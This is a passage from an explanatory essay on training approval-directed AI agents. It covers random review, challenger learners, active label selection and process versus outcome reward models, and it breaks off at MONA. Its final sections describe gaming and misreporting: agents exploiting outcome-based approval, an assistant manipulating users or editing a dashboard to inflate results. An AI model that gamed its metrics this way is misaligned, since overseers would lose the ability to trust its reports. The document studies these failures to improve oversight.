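Random review also keeps the labels up to date, and it can expose a coincidence that the system learned from its original training data. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes labelling a random subset of the system's decisions while it is in use. The choice to label comes after the decision, and the learner must be unable to predict it. If $L$ is 1 for a reviewed decision and 0 otherwise, then

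$$P(s,a \mid L=1) \;=\; P(s,a \mid L=0)$$

Reviewed and unreviewed decisions therefore have the same expected error rate, so a learner that does well on the reviewed decisions must also be doing well, on average, on the others. Suppose the office assistant has learned that any contract with "final" in its file name is ready to send, and in March staff start using the word for drafts. The resulting mistakes will be about as common among the emails reviewed that month as among the rest.

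The guarantee doesn't ensure that the average is good, or that next month's decisions will resemble this month's, so the reviews have to continue. It also doesn't prevent harm from an unreviewed mistake. Christiano thinks the full precautions would be excessive for most systems, and that researchers would probably never need cryptographically secure random numbers to choose their training cases. He is interested in whether supervised learning could still work for very powerful systems.

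The main weakness of random review is that it misses most rare mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one decision in 10,000 is seriously bad. If the overseer reviews 240 random decisions a day, she sees a seriously bad one every 42 days on average, while the assistant makes about 420 of them in that time. She has a 37% chance of seeing none in 42 days, and needs 125 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By contrast, if she disapproves of 10% of all decisions, one day's reviews are enough to estimate that rate to within about four percentage points.

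### A second learner that challenges proposals

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, also on Arbital, Christiano adds a second learner to decide which proposals deserve a person's attention. The procedure works as follows:

1. Learner A proposes an action. With 99% probability, the system takes it and moves on.
2. Otherwise, learner B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it doesn't, the system takes the action and B receives a payoff of 0.
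3. If B challenges, the system notifies the human operator.
4. The operator examines the proposal with help from other approval-directed agents. These follow the same procedure, except that B gets a chance to challenge every action they propose.
5. She gives A a payoff of +1 or −1 for the quality of its proposal, and gives B +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system takes no action on the challenged proposal and asks A for a new one.

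These payoffs determine when B should challenge. If the operator has a probability $q$ of finding a challenge appropriate, B's expected payoff from making it is

$$q-(1-q) \;=\; 2q-1$$

This exceeds 0 only when $q$ is above one half. If the operator counts a challenge as appropriate only when the proposal turns out to be bad, B should ignore an email with a 10% chance of being a disaster. The operator could instead reward well-founded suspicion, or the designers could lower the threshold to 10% by reducing the penalty for a needless challenge from 1 to 1/9.

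In the example with ten seriously bad decisions a day, 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions reach B, and on average these include one bad decision every ten days. Even a perfect challenger would show the operator a bad decision only about four times as often as random review does, though it would take far less of her time. Because B is software, the designers could have it examine every decision, as it does for the operator's assistants. But if it wrongly challenged 0.24% of the good decisions, those false alarms would use up all 240 reviews.

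B also gets no verdict on the proposals it lets through. If it wrongly treats unread contracts as safe, it never challenges one and never receives a payoff that would correct it. A gets no score for those contracts either. The operator could find the mistake by also reviewing a small random sample of unchallenged proposals, but Christiano's procedure doesn't include this step.

Christiano is more concerned about whether the operator can judge the proposals she sees. A has to explain its actions, and he notes that training a system to fly a drone seems much easier than training it to explain why a particular motor command was right. A might also learn to propose actions that don't work but that nobody can effectively criticise. He had once planned to screen A's and B's outputs with a slightly less intelligent filter, but dropped the idea because A and B might implicitly communicate with the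 filter. He thought developers could implement the current procedure, but expected it to perform worse than the best systems in most domains.

### Asking where the predictor is unsure

In active learning, the approval predictor's own uncertainty usually determines which actions the overseer reviews, so no separate challenger is needed. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, to work by Lewis and Gale in 1994. This rule selects the action whose label the predictor is least confident about. Other rules select the action with the smallest gap between the two likeliest labels, or the one whose label would probably change the model most. For yes-or-no verdicts, the first two rules both pick the action whose predicted chance of approval is closest to 50%.

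A prediction of 50% can have two causes, however. The manager may be inconsistent about an action, in which case another label won't help much. Or she may have a firm view that the predictor hasn't learned yet. Designers can try to tell these apart by training an ensemble, a group of $M$ predictors that all fit the existing labels but may disagree about new cases. If predictor $m$ gives a probability of approval $p_m$, the expected information from asking is

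$$I \;=\; H\!\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50% chance and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose ten predictors each give one email a 50% chance of approval. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each individual prediction, so asking the overseer about this email should provide no information. For another email, five predictors give it 95% and five give it 5%. The average is still 50%, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the expected information is 0.71 bits. Uncertainty sampling would treat the two emails the same. The variance of the predictions, a simpler measure, also distinguishes them. It is 0 for the first email and 0.20 for the second.

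### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

Asghari and colleagues chose comparisons by this kind of variance and reported an unusually large saving in labels. They describe the savings in earlier work as two- to fivefold. They started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. For each prompt, the model produced two answers and a simulated person chose between them. The table shows the four algorithms they compared.

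| Algorithm | Which answers it compares | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random answers from the starting model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two random answers from the latest model | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Two random answers out of 16 from the current model | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The two answers out of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain | After every 64 labels |

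For the last method, Asghari and colleagues attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased the parameter count by well under 5%. Each network estimated the chance that one answer would beat the other, and the algorithm chose the pair of answers whose estimates varied most across the networks.

One prompt was to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a choice between them would provide almost no information. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

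The researchers measured how often the simulated person preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the result that the offline method reached with 200,000.

Information-directed exploration gained both from choosing better comparisons and from updating the models as labels arrived, whereas the offline method always labelled answers from the starting model. Earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive number to every training signal. Comparing the last two rows of the table is a fairer test of selection. Information-directed exploration did better there too, but the tenfold figure doesn't measure that difference.

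The algorithm also chose which answers to compare for each prompt, but did not select the prompts. An office assistant using the same method would still need the manager's judgement in every situation, and could choose only which two drafts to show. Asghari and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work.

The simulated person was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It converted the scores of two answers into a probability of preferring one over the other, then sampled a choice using that probability. This made its choices noisy, but they did not drift through fatigue or rising standards. The same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the final models, so the experiment shows how quickly the algorithms learned to produce answers the simulator preferred.

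The projected thousandfold gain is even less certain. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve $w(n) = 1-0.5(n/a)^{-b}$ to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, choosing $a$ and $b$ to match the results. Extending the curves suggests that a million labels could match the win rate the offline method would reach with a billion. This projection assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. The report also deliberately omits details that other researchers would need to reproduce the results.

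### Studies in which random selection did as well

Tests with human labels have given less encouraging results. The 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games also used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which clips people compared. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports that this improved efficiency in about three-quarters of the tasks.

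Gleave and Irving tried similar methods on human comparisons of text summaries. At each step, the algorithm scored 16 randomly drawn comparisons and revealed the human label for the one it rated most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and a third method all failed to do significantly better than random selection.

Part of the explanation may be that people's choices were much noisier for some pairs than for others, so uncertainty sampling wasted labels on pairs that people found hard to choose between. Ensemble variance should avoid that problem, but it predicted the model's error poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.36 in a test with known answer probabilities. Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too similar because all came from the same pretrained model. If so, pretraining helps the model learn more from a few hundred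 labels but also makes it harder to choose which pairs to label.

Their method could choose only from existing comparisons, while Asghari and colleagues' could choose from 120 possible pairs of new answers to each prompt. Near-duplicates are common among answers to one prompt, so much of the benefit may come from avoiding them. But Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, also generated new answers during training and found little or no benefit from active selection. Their models had at most seven billion parameters, and their labels came from reward models and the GPT-5 family.

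Oh and colleagues tested only one strategy, which picked the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in the model's implied scores. They also used the labels to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model, an approach that Asghari and colleagues had found uncompetitive. Their results therefore don't rule out a benefit from selecting by ensemble variance.

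Active selection did help stabilise the weakest model, Gemma-2B. When it trained for harmlessness on randomly selected pairs, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, because some training runs collapsed. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. Oh and colleagues consider this benefit too narrow to justify a method that made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. However, the extra time is computing time, and an overseer's time may be much scarcer.

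*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, but it matched or beat methods with fixed selection rules while using as little as one-sixth as much labelled data. Favouring large differences therefore doesn't by itself explain why Oh and colleagues found no benefit.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) shows that the selection rule and the source of the labels both matter. Zhou and Biyik trained reward models for 12 simulated control tasks from only 68 comparisons per task. With simulated labels, choosing comparisons by expected information beat random selection for all five methods of estimating uncertainty. When comparisons were chosen by ensemble-style disagreement or entropy, the two best of these methods did no better than random selection.

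Zhou and Biyik then used human labels from a crowd. None of the five methods fitted the labels well, and active selection improved none of them. They say the likely reason is that people in the crowd had different preferences, which a model of a single annotator can't represent. An approval-directed agent usually has one overseer, so it avoids that problem. But a real overseer would be less consistent than the annotator who was simulated, who always preferred the behaviour with the higher total reward.

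These studies mostly measure average performance, which barely changes if one decision in 10,000 is wrong. A method that does no better than random selection on their tests could still be much better at finding rare mistakes, if the predictor is unsure about them. It won't help with the confident errors that pseudo-labelling can entrench, such as a 97% estimate for unread contracts.

### Correcting for selective review

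Suppose a program flags 1,000 of the assistant's 100,000 daily decisions as risky, and these include all ten seriously bad ones (the figures are invented). Each day, the overseer reviews 120 randomly chosen flagged decisions and 120 of the rest. She sees an average of 1.2 seriously bad decisions a day, 50 times as many as she would if she chose all 240 at random from the full 100,000.

Taken at face value, her reviews would suggest that 0.5% of all decisions are bad, when the true rate is 0.01%. To correct this, the designers can count each reviewed decision according to how many it represents. A flagged one represents $1{,}000/120 \approx 8.3$ decisions, and an unflagged one represents $99{,}000/120 = 825$. The estimate becomes

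$$\frac{1.2 \times 8.33 + 0 \times 825}{100{,}000} \;=\; 0.01\%$$

If the program flags only five of the ten bad decisions, the weighted estimate is still right on average, but the overseer sees one of the other five only once every 165 days, compared with once every 83 days under purely random review. When she sees one, it counts as 825 bad decisions, so the estimate for that day jumps to over 0.8%.

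Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for the more complicated case in which a learner picks actions one at a time and each choice depends on the labels so far. If it picks $M$ actions from a pool of $N$, the weight for the $m$-th label is

$$v_m \;=\; 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the learner picked that action from those still unlabelled. With purely random selection, $q_m$ is $1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1. An action that was twice as likely to be picked gets a weight of about one half when the pool is much larger than the number of labels. The weighted average of the predictor's errors on the labelled actions is then an unbiased estimate of its error overall.

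Every unlabelled action must have some chance of being picked for review, as in Christiano's chain of labels. Always picking the action the learner is most uncertain about breaks this condition. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise using the preferred selection rule, or turning the rule's scores into probabilities so that uncertain actions are more likely, but not guaranteed, to be picked.

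The first suggestion satisfies the condition but can waste most of the labels. Suppose the overseer picks a quarter of her 240 reviews at random and uses the rule to choose the single most uncertain decision for each of the others. A decision that only the random draw could have picked gets a weight of about 4. A decision chosen by the rule had a probability of about 0.75 of being picked, and the weights of such decisions average only about 0.001. The corrected estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the 60 random reviews. The second suggestion allows the probabilities to be spread more evenly, so the other 180 reviews can also contribute.

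Correcting the bias doesn't always improve training. Farquhar and colleagues found that the corrective weights helped with simple models such as linear regression, where each example affects the whole fitted function, but could be useless or harmful for deep neural networks. These networks tend to overfit their few labelled examples, and the bias from active selection can partly offset this. The weights are therefore more likely to help when designers fit only a linear layer on top of fixed features than when they adjust the whole network.

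The correction is still useful for measuring a predictor's accuracy, again provided that the predictor hasn't trained on the same labels. The overseer could keep her 60 random reviews a day out of training. After 30 days she would have 1,800, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. She could use the other 180 reviews a day on the actions whose labels would improve the predictor most.

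## Deriving judgements of single steps from final results

In mathematics, researchers can measure how well outcome data replaces judgements of actions. A program can easily check a final answer, but checking each step usually takes a person, so researchers can derive step judgements from final answers and compare them with human ones. So far, the derived judgements have helped models choose solutions with correct answers, but they have been much worse at finding mistakes. Correctness is also narrower than approval, since the office assistant can fill in a contract without an error and still send it before the manager wants it sent.

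Outcome supervision trains a model on final results, and process supervision trains it on process labels, which judge each step. The corresponding reward models are called outcome reward models and process reward models. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that a learner under outcome supervision can read every step but has no process labels, so it can detect a bad step only by its effect on results. The assistant is in the same position when it learns from an office log without ratings.

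### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the answer. Steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

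In the table, the models trained on final answers were also given five worked examples. Each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model then selected one.

| Training | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
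| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many correct answers as training on full human solutions, with far less human input, but more of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning. One solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks.

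The fourth row is the most encouraging for anyone hoping to use fewer labels. That model never learned from a human step label, yet only 5.5% of its correct answers contained a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues think this is because the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% with the final-answer labels it was trained on. This may be because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer.

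The small differences near the bottom of the table mean little. The 4.4% figure averages two raters' judgements. It would be 0.6% if both raters had to report a mistake, or 8.3% if one was enough. The process reward model also started from the outcome reward model's parameters, so it was trained on final answers before step labels.

### 800,000 human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset, and annotators rated each step positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative step. They knew the final answer but had no reference solution. To qualify, annotators had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions.

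The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. One overseer making 240 judgements a day would need more than nine years to produce that many labels.

A process reward model trained on these labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, well above the rate for an outcome reward model. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

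The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large process reward model to label solutions in place of human annotators, and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. Process supervision worked best at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than labels from checking final answers, presumably because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

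Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to credit assignment, the problem of working out which step caused a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of solutions to a hard problem are wrong. Learning that a particular solution is wrong then provides only 0.15 bits of information, because most solutions are. If the solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, learning where it is provides another 3.3 bits.

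The results don't necessarily contradict the similar error rates on GSM8K. In the controlled comparison, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as the number of labels grew.

The researchers also used final answers to choose which solutions people should label. They showed annotators solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose answers were wrong, since the model must have scored at least one step incorrectly. In simulations, each label chosen through this kind of active learning was worth about 2.6 randomly chosen ones. The office assistant could similarly ask the manager about emails that its predictor rated highly but that she later recalled.

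### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labels with a procedure that needs only final answers:

1. A language model writes a solution to a problem whose answer is known.
2. A second model, the completer, takes the solution up to step $t$ and finishes it $N$ times.
3. A program checks each final answer.
4. The step's soft label is the share of completions that are right. Its hard label is 1 if any of them is right and 0 otherwise.
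5. After repeating this for every step, the researchers train a process reward model on the labels.

If $a_j$ is the answer from completion $j$ and $a^*$ is the correct answer, the soft label is

$$\hat q_t \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat q_t] \;=\; P_{\text{completer}}(\text{right answer}\mid \text{solution up to step } t)$$

Wang, Li and colleagues used eight completions per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions. They then used their process reward model to choose among 256 solutions that another model, DeepSeek-67B, had written for each MATH problem. It chose a correct one 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for majority voting. In reinforcement learning, it raised another model's score on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8%.

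Math-Shepherd's reward model also chose better solutions than a process reward model trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest this is because their dataset was four times as large and because PRM800K's labels are for solutions written by GPT-4, which differ from those of the models they tested. Developers can use completions to label new solutions from whichever model they are training, so the labels don't go out of date as the model changes.

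### A wrong step that scores 0.625

The labels estimate the completer's chance of success, which can be high after a wrong step and low after a correct one. Suppose a solution contains an arithmetic slip, and the completer notices it and recovers in five of its eight attempts. The slip gets a soft label of $5/8 = 0.625$. In another solution, a valid first step towards a very hard proof leads to the right answer only twice, so it gets 0.25. (Both cases are invented.)

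The estimate of 0.625 from eight completions is also rough, with a standard error of about 0.17. If a valid step in place of the slip would have led to success 70% of the time, a learner would need about 620 completions of each step to detect the difference, according to the earlier approximation for comparing two versions of an email. Even then, the result would show only that one step was more promising than the other.

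Hard labels make the slip look entirely correct, since one success is enough. If a wrong step has a chance $p$ of leading to a right answer in each attempt, its hard label is 1 with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For $p = 0.2$, this is 59% with four completions and 83% with eight. Extra completions can therefore make hard labels worse. Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were right 86% of the time with four completions, but less often with more.

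A step's label also depends on the completer's ability. Wang, Li and colleagues got better labels from larger completers, because a weak completer often fails even after a correct step. But a strong completer can reach the right answer even after a wrong step. In a preliminary experiment, *Athena* (2025) used a reasoning model that often catches and corrects mistakes, and more than 98% of steps were labelled "correct".

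*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "process reward model" for two kinds of model. One judges whether a step is correct, and the other predicts whether the solution will succeed. An approval-directed agent needs something closer to the first.

### Completions, model judges and people

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on step labels from three sources and tested each model in two ways. In the first test, the model chose the best of eight solutions, and they scored the choice only by its final answer. In the second, ProcessBench, the model had to find the first mistake in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score, out of 100, combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

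| Source of step labels | Training examples | Correct answers, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgements | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best results for finding mistakes, despite using less than a third as many examples. The order reverses for final answers, though the differences are small and all three models did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions, while the human labels cover different ones.

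Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step. A model that judges steps well gives these solutions low scores, which may count against it when only the final answer is used to evaluate it. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Averaged over four sets of problems, a model trained on PRM800K detected the mistake in 38.2% of them, while one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data detected it in 3.8%.

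The difference also affects how designers should combine step scores. If each score is the chance that a step is correct, multiplying the scores can estimate the chance that the whole solution is correct. But completion-based scores are repeated forecasts of the same result. Ten forecasts of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, although the solution has a 90% chance of success. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked better for models that produce completion-based scores.

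They improved the labels by keeping a solution only if the completions and a language model's judgement agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it worked about as well as training on all the language model's labels. Using a larger, similarly filtered set, they built a seven-billion-parameter model that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and detected 53.9% of the mistakes behind right answers, which is better than the model trained on human labels. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when asked to check the solutions, so specialised training isn't always the best way to get step judgements.

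### Step scores without step labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid generating completions altogether. They start with two copies of a language model, leave one unchanged, and train the other so that the following score is high for solutions with right answers and low for the rest:

$$r(y) \;=\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;=\; \sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

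Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained and unchanged copies assign to solution $y$, and $\beta$ sets the scale. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step. These terms serve as step scores, even though training used only final answers.

Let $q_t$ be the sum of the terms up to step $t$. Yuan and colleagues prove that

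$$q_t \;=\; \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\;\middle|\;y_{\le t}\right]$$

The proof uses the fact that $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the trained copy's probability of the whole solution divided by the unchanged copy's. Averaging over everything the unchanged copy might write next weights each continuation by that copy's probability of writing it, which cancels the same probability in the denominator. The trained copy's probabilities for the continuations add up to 1, so only the ratio for the steps so far remains.

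The running total is therefore a kind of average score over the ways the solution might continue. For a fixed scoring function, it lies between the ordinary average, which resembles a soft label, and the maximum, which resembles a hard label. Computing it takes less compute than sampling completions, but it still measures how well the solution is likely to turn out, so a wrong step can keep a high total if the model usually recovers from it.

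Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. When they chose among solutions by each one's lowest step score, the method found more correct answers than their own version of Math-Shepherd, whose data collection took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve results further. This shows that completion-based labels added little to what the method learned from final answers, though human labels might add more. Two models that used this approach scored only about 31 on ProcessBench in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but differences in training data may partly explain the low scores.

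*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason about a solution, give an explicit verdict on each step, then predict whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on that prediction. If the model can predict the result reliably only by checking the steps, training should favour careful checking, and designers can then use the step verdicts. But nothing penalises a wrong step verdict when the overall prediction is right, and training puts less pressure on the model to check the steps if it can guess the result from the type of problem.

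### How few human labels are enough?

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used only about 8,000 human labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K. They asked a reasoning model to write a check of each solution, ending with a verdict on every step. They kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts all matched the human labels, then trained other models to write checks like these.

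The resulting models scored up to eight points higher on ProcessBench than conventional process reward models trained on 712,000 labels. They were also better at choosing solutions in two subjects outside their training, leading by eight percentage points in physics and 4.5 in programming. The physics test had only 86 questions, so that lead is about seven questions.

In one version of the same experiments, the researchers tested outcome data directly by ignoring the step labels and keeping any check whose final verdict matched the correctness of the solution's answer. This kept 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 for the stricter filter, but produced a substantially worse process reward model.

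A simple calculation suggests that this is because the outcome filter admits far more checks that reach the right conclusion by luck. The 1,000 checks used about eight step labels each. A check with random verdicts would match all eight labels about 0.4% of the time, but would match a single final verdict half the time. Checks of the office assistant's single actions would have the same weakness, because each would have only one rating to match. The manager could make the filter stricter by rating several decisions within one task.

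At 240 judgements a day, 8,000 labels would take her about 33 days. Khalifa and colleagues also warn that their models' scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, and that once a model has judged one step to be wrong, it is more likely to reject later ones. Overconfident scores would be a problem for an assistant that has to decide when to ask its overseer.

### Judging the steps of tool-using agents

Since early 2026, researchers have built similar tests for agents that use software, where each step is an action instead of a line of reasoning. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) converts records from four existing tests into single decisions. A model is given the user's request and everything that has happened since, and must tell a correct next action from an incorrect one. The model's input is close to what an approval predictor would receive.

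*AgentProcessBench* (2026) used human labels to test how well 20 language models judge an agent's steps. Even capable models tended to be too generous, and they had trouble recognising neutral steps, which neither help nor harm. Adding step judgements to outcome judgements still helped in choosing the best of several attempts. For the office assistant, an overly generous predictor could cause problems because it would tend to approve actions that the manager would reject.

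*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses step judgements to train agents that operate desktop programs. The method scores an agent's steps after each task is complete. The researchers compare the scores with human labels on two benchmarks, then combine them with the outcome reward in reinforcement learning. Their baselines include training on outcomes alone, which helps a designer decide whether step judgements are worth the extra work. However, the human labels record whether an action was good for the task, not whether a particular user wanted the agent to take it.

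### What carries over to approval?

Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than in other domains. A wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely, so a model trained to predict whether the answer will be right can do better by learning which steps are wrong. Elsewhere, an objectionable action may improve the measured result. They give the example of an assistant that gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

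Suppose that, in the unread contract example, sending the contract at once leads to a signature in seven of eight continuations, while waiting for the manager to read it leads to one in six of eight, because some clients lose interest. The completion-based labels would be 0.875 for sending and 0.75 for waiting, but the manager rates sending 0.2 and waiting 0.9. More continuations would make the labels more precise estimates of the signature rate without bringing them closer to her ratings.

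The assistant would also struggle to produce the continuations. A mathematical completer can restart from the same step as often as necessary, but the assistant can't send a client the same contract eight times and get eight first reactions. It would have to simulate the replies with an outcome model, and that model's errors would enter the labels.

Designers could replace the checkable answer with the manager's rating of the finished job. A continuation would then count as a success if she approved of the whole job, including how the assistant did it. But a contract with 40 decisions and eight continuations for each would require 320 ratings, more than she can give in a day. A learned predictor could supply most of them, though it would add its own mistakes.

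Methods that start from human step labels carry over more easily, because they don't need a checkable answer. The assistant could write out a check of each past decision, and its designers could keep the checks that match the manager's ratings. This depends on whether the assistant can infer her reasons. A reasoning model can already explain why an arithmetic step is wrong, but it may have to guess why she objected to an email, and a check that gives the wrong reason can still match her rating.

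Another approach is to create bad examples on purpose. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses formal logic checks to generate solutions whose first mistake is in a known place. Designers could similarly take an approved contract episode and delete the step in which the manager read the document. That would produce reliable labels for any rule she has stated clearly, but none for preferences nobody has written down.

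Zhang and colleagues' filter would be riskier to copy. A solution with a wrong step and a right answer will usually fail their agreement test, because the step looks correct when judged by its completions but wrong when judged by the language model. Their reward model could still detect such mistakes, perhaps because an algebra error looks much the same whether or not the final answer is right. But if unread contracts almost always get signed, a filter that required signatures and approval judgements to agree would leave the predictor almost no examples of the manager's objection to learn from.

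## What goes wrong when outcome data stands in for approval

Approval-direction is meant to block plans that the overseer wouldn't endorse in advance. A predictor trained on outcomes weakens this protection, because it can favour an action that has worked before even if the overseer never understood why it worked. In experiments at Google DeepMind, agents learned to exploit approval that depended on what their actions led to. Even a predictor trained only on the overseer's judgements will overrate some actions, and an agent that searches for the highest score tends to find them.

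### Approving an action because it worked before

Suppose that, in the office assistant's logs, clients sign 70% of contracts when the email includes the phrase "while this offer is open", and 50% otherwise. The manager sees nothing wrong with the phrase and approves it because of its record. But the phrase works because clients wrongly think the price is about to rise, and she would reject it if she knew that.

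In an online exchange about this kind of case, the researcher Wei Dai asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale she didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that could never take them would be less useful. Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve such an action once experience showed that it works. Christiano answered that if she accepts the argument "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something she doesn't, such as why an action that looked good was not actually good.

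He also conceded that overseers need this kind of reasoning. People often expect an action to go well because "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past", and an overseer who ignored such evidence would lose too much performance. But if she uses it, the risk returns even when she rates every action in advance.

Dai objected that people run the same risk when they make their own decisions. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try many defences, find one that happens to fool the detector, and use it more often. Christiano thought that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why their decisions work, unless they get lucky or run a very powerful search. The second exception applies to training an agent, which is a powerful search.

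A longer record doesn't necessarily help. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that emails with the phrase are good, and $H_2$ the hypothesis that they only look good wherever the manager can check. Both predict success in every case she checks, so after $n$ successes

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid n)}{P(H_2 \mid n)} \;=\; \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times 1^n$$

If she starts by thinking $H_1$ is 20 times as likely as $H_2$, she should still think so after 10,000 signed contracts. To learn more, she has to find out why the phrase works or check something that isn't in the log.

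### Outcomes that leave out what matters

A measured outcome can also omit what the overseer cares about. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent can alter the score on a display, which is a good guide to performance until the agent changes it. Suppose the office assistant can edit the dashboard that shows how many contracts clients have signed, and does so in one episode in 1,000. If the manager labels 240 random episodes, there is a 79% chance that none includes an edit. In that case, her labels fit "she approves of signed contracts" and "she approves of a high number on the dashboard" equally well.

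An assistant trained on a predictor that learned the second rule has an incentive to edit the dashboard far more often. If edits rise to one episode in ten, about 24 of 240 new labels will cover edited episodes, and those labels can correct the predictor. But this works only if the manager can see the edits. If she judges episodes by looking at the dashboard, more labels will strengthen the wrong rule.

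### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method that tries to keep results out of approval. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. When it scores an action $a$ in situation $s$, MONA leaves out the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would count and adds an approval reward:

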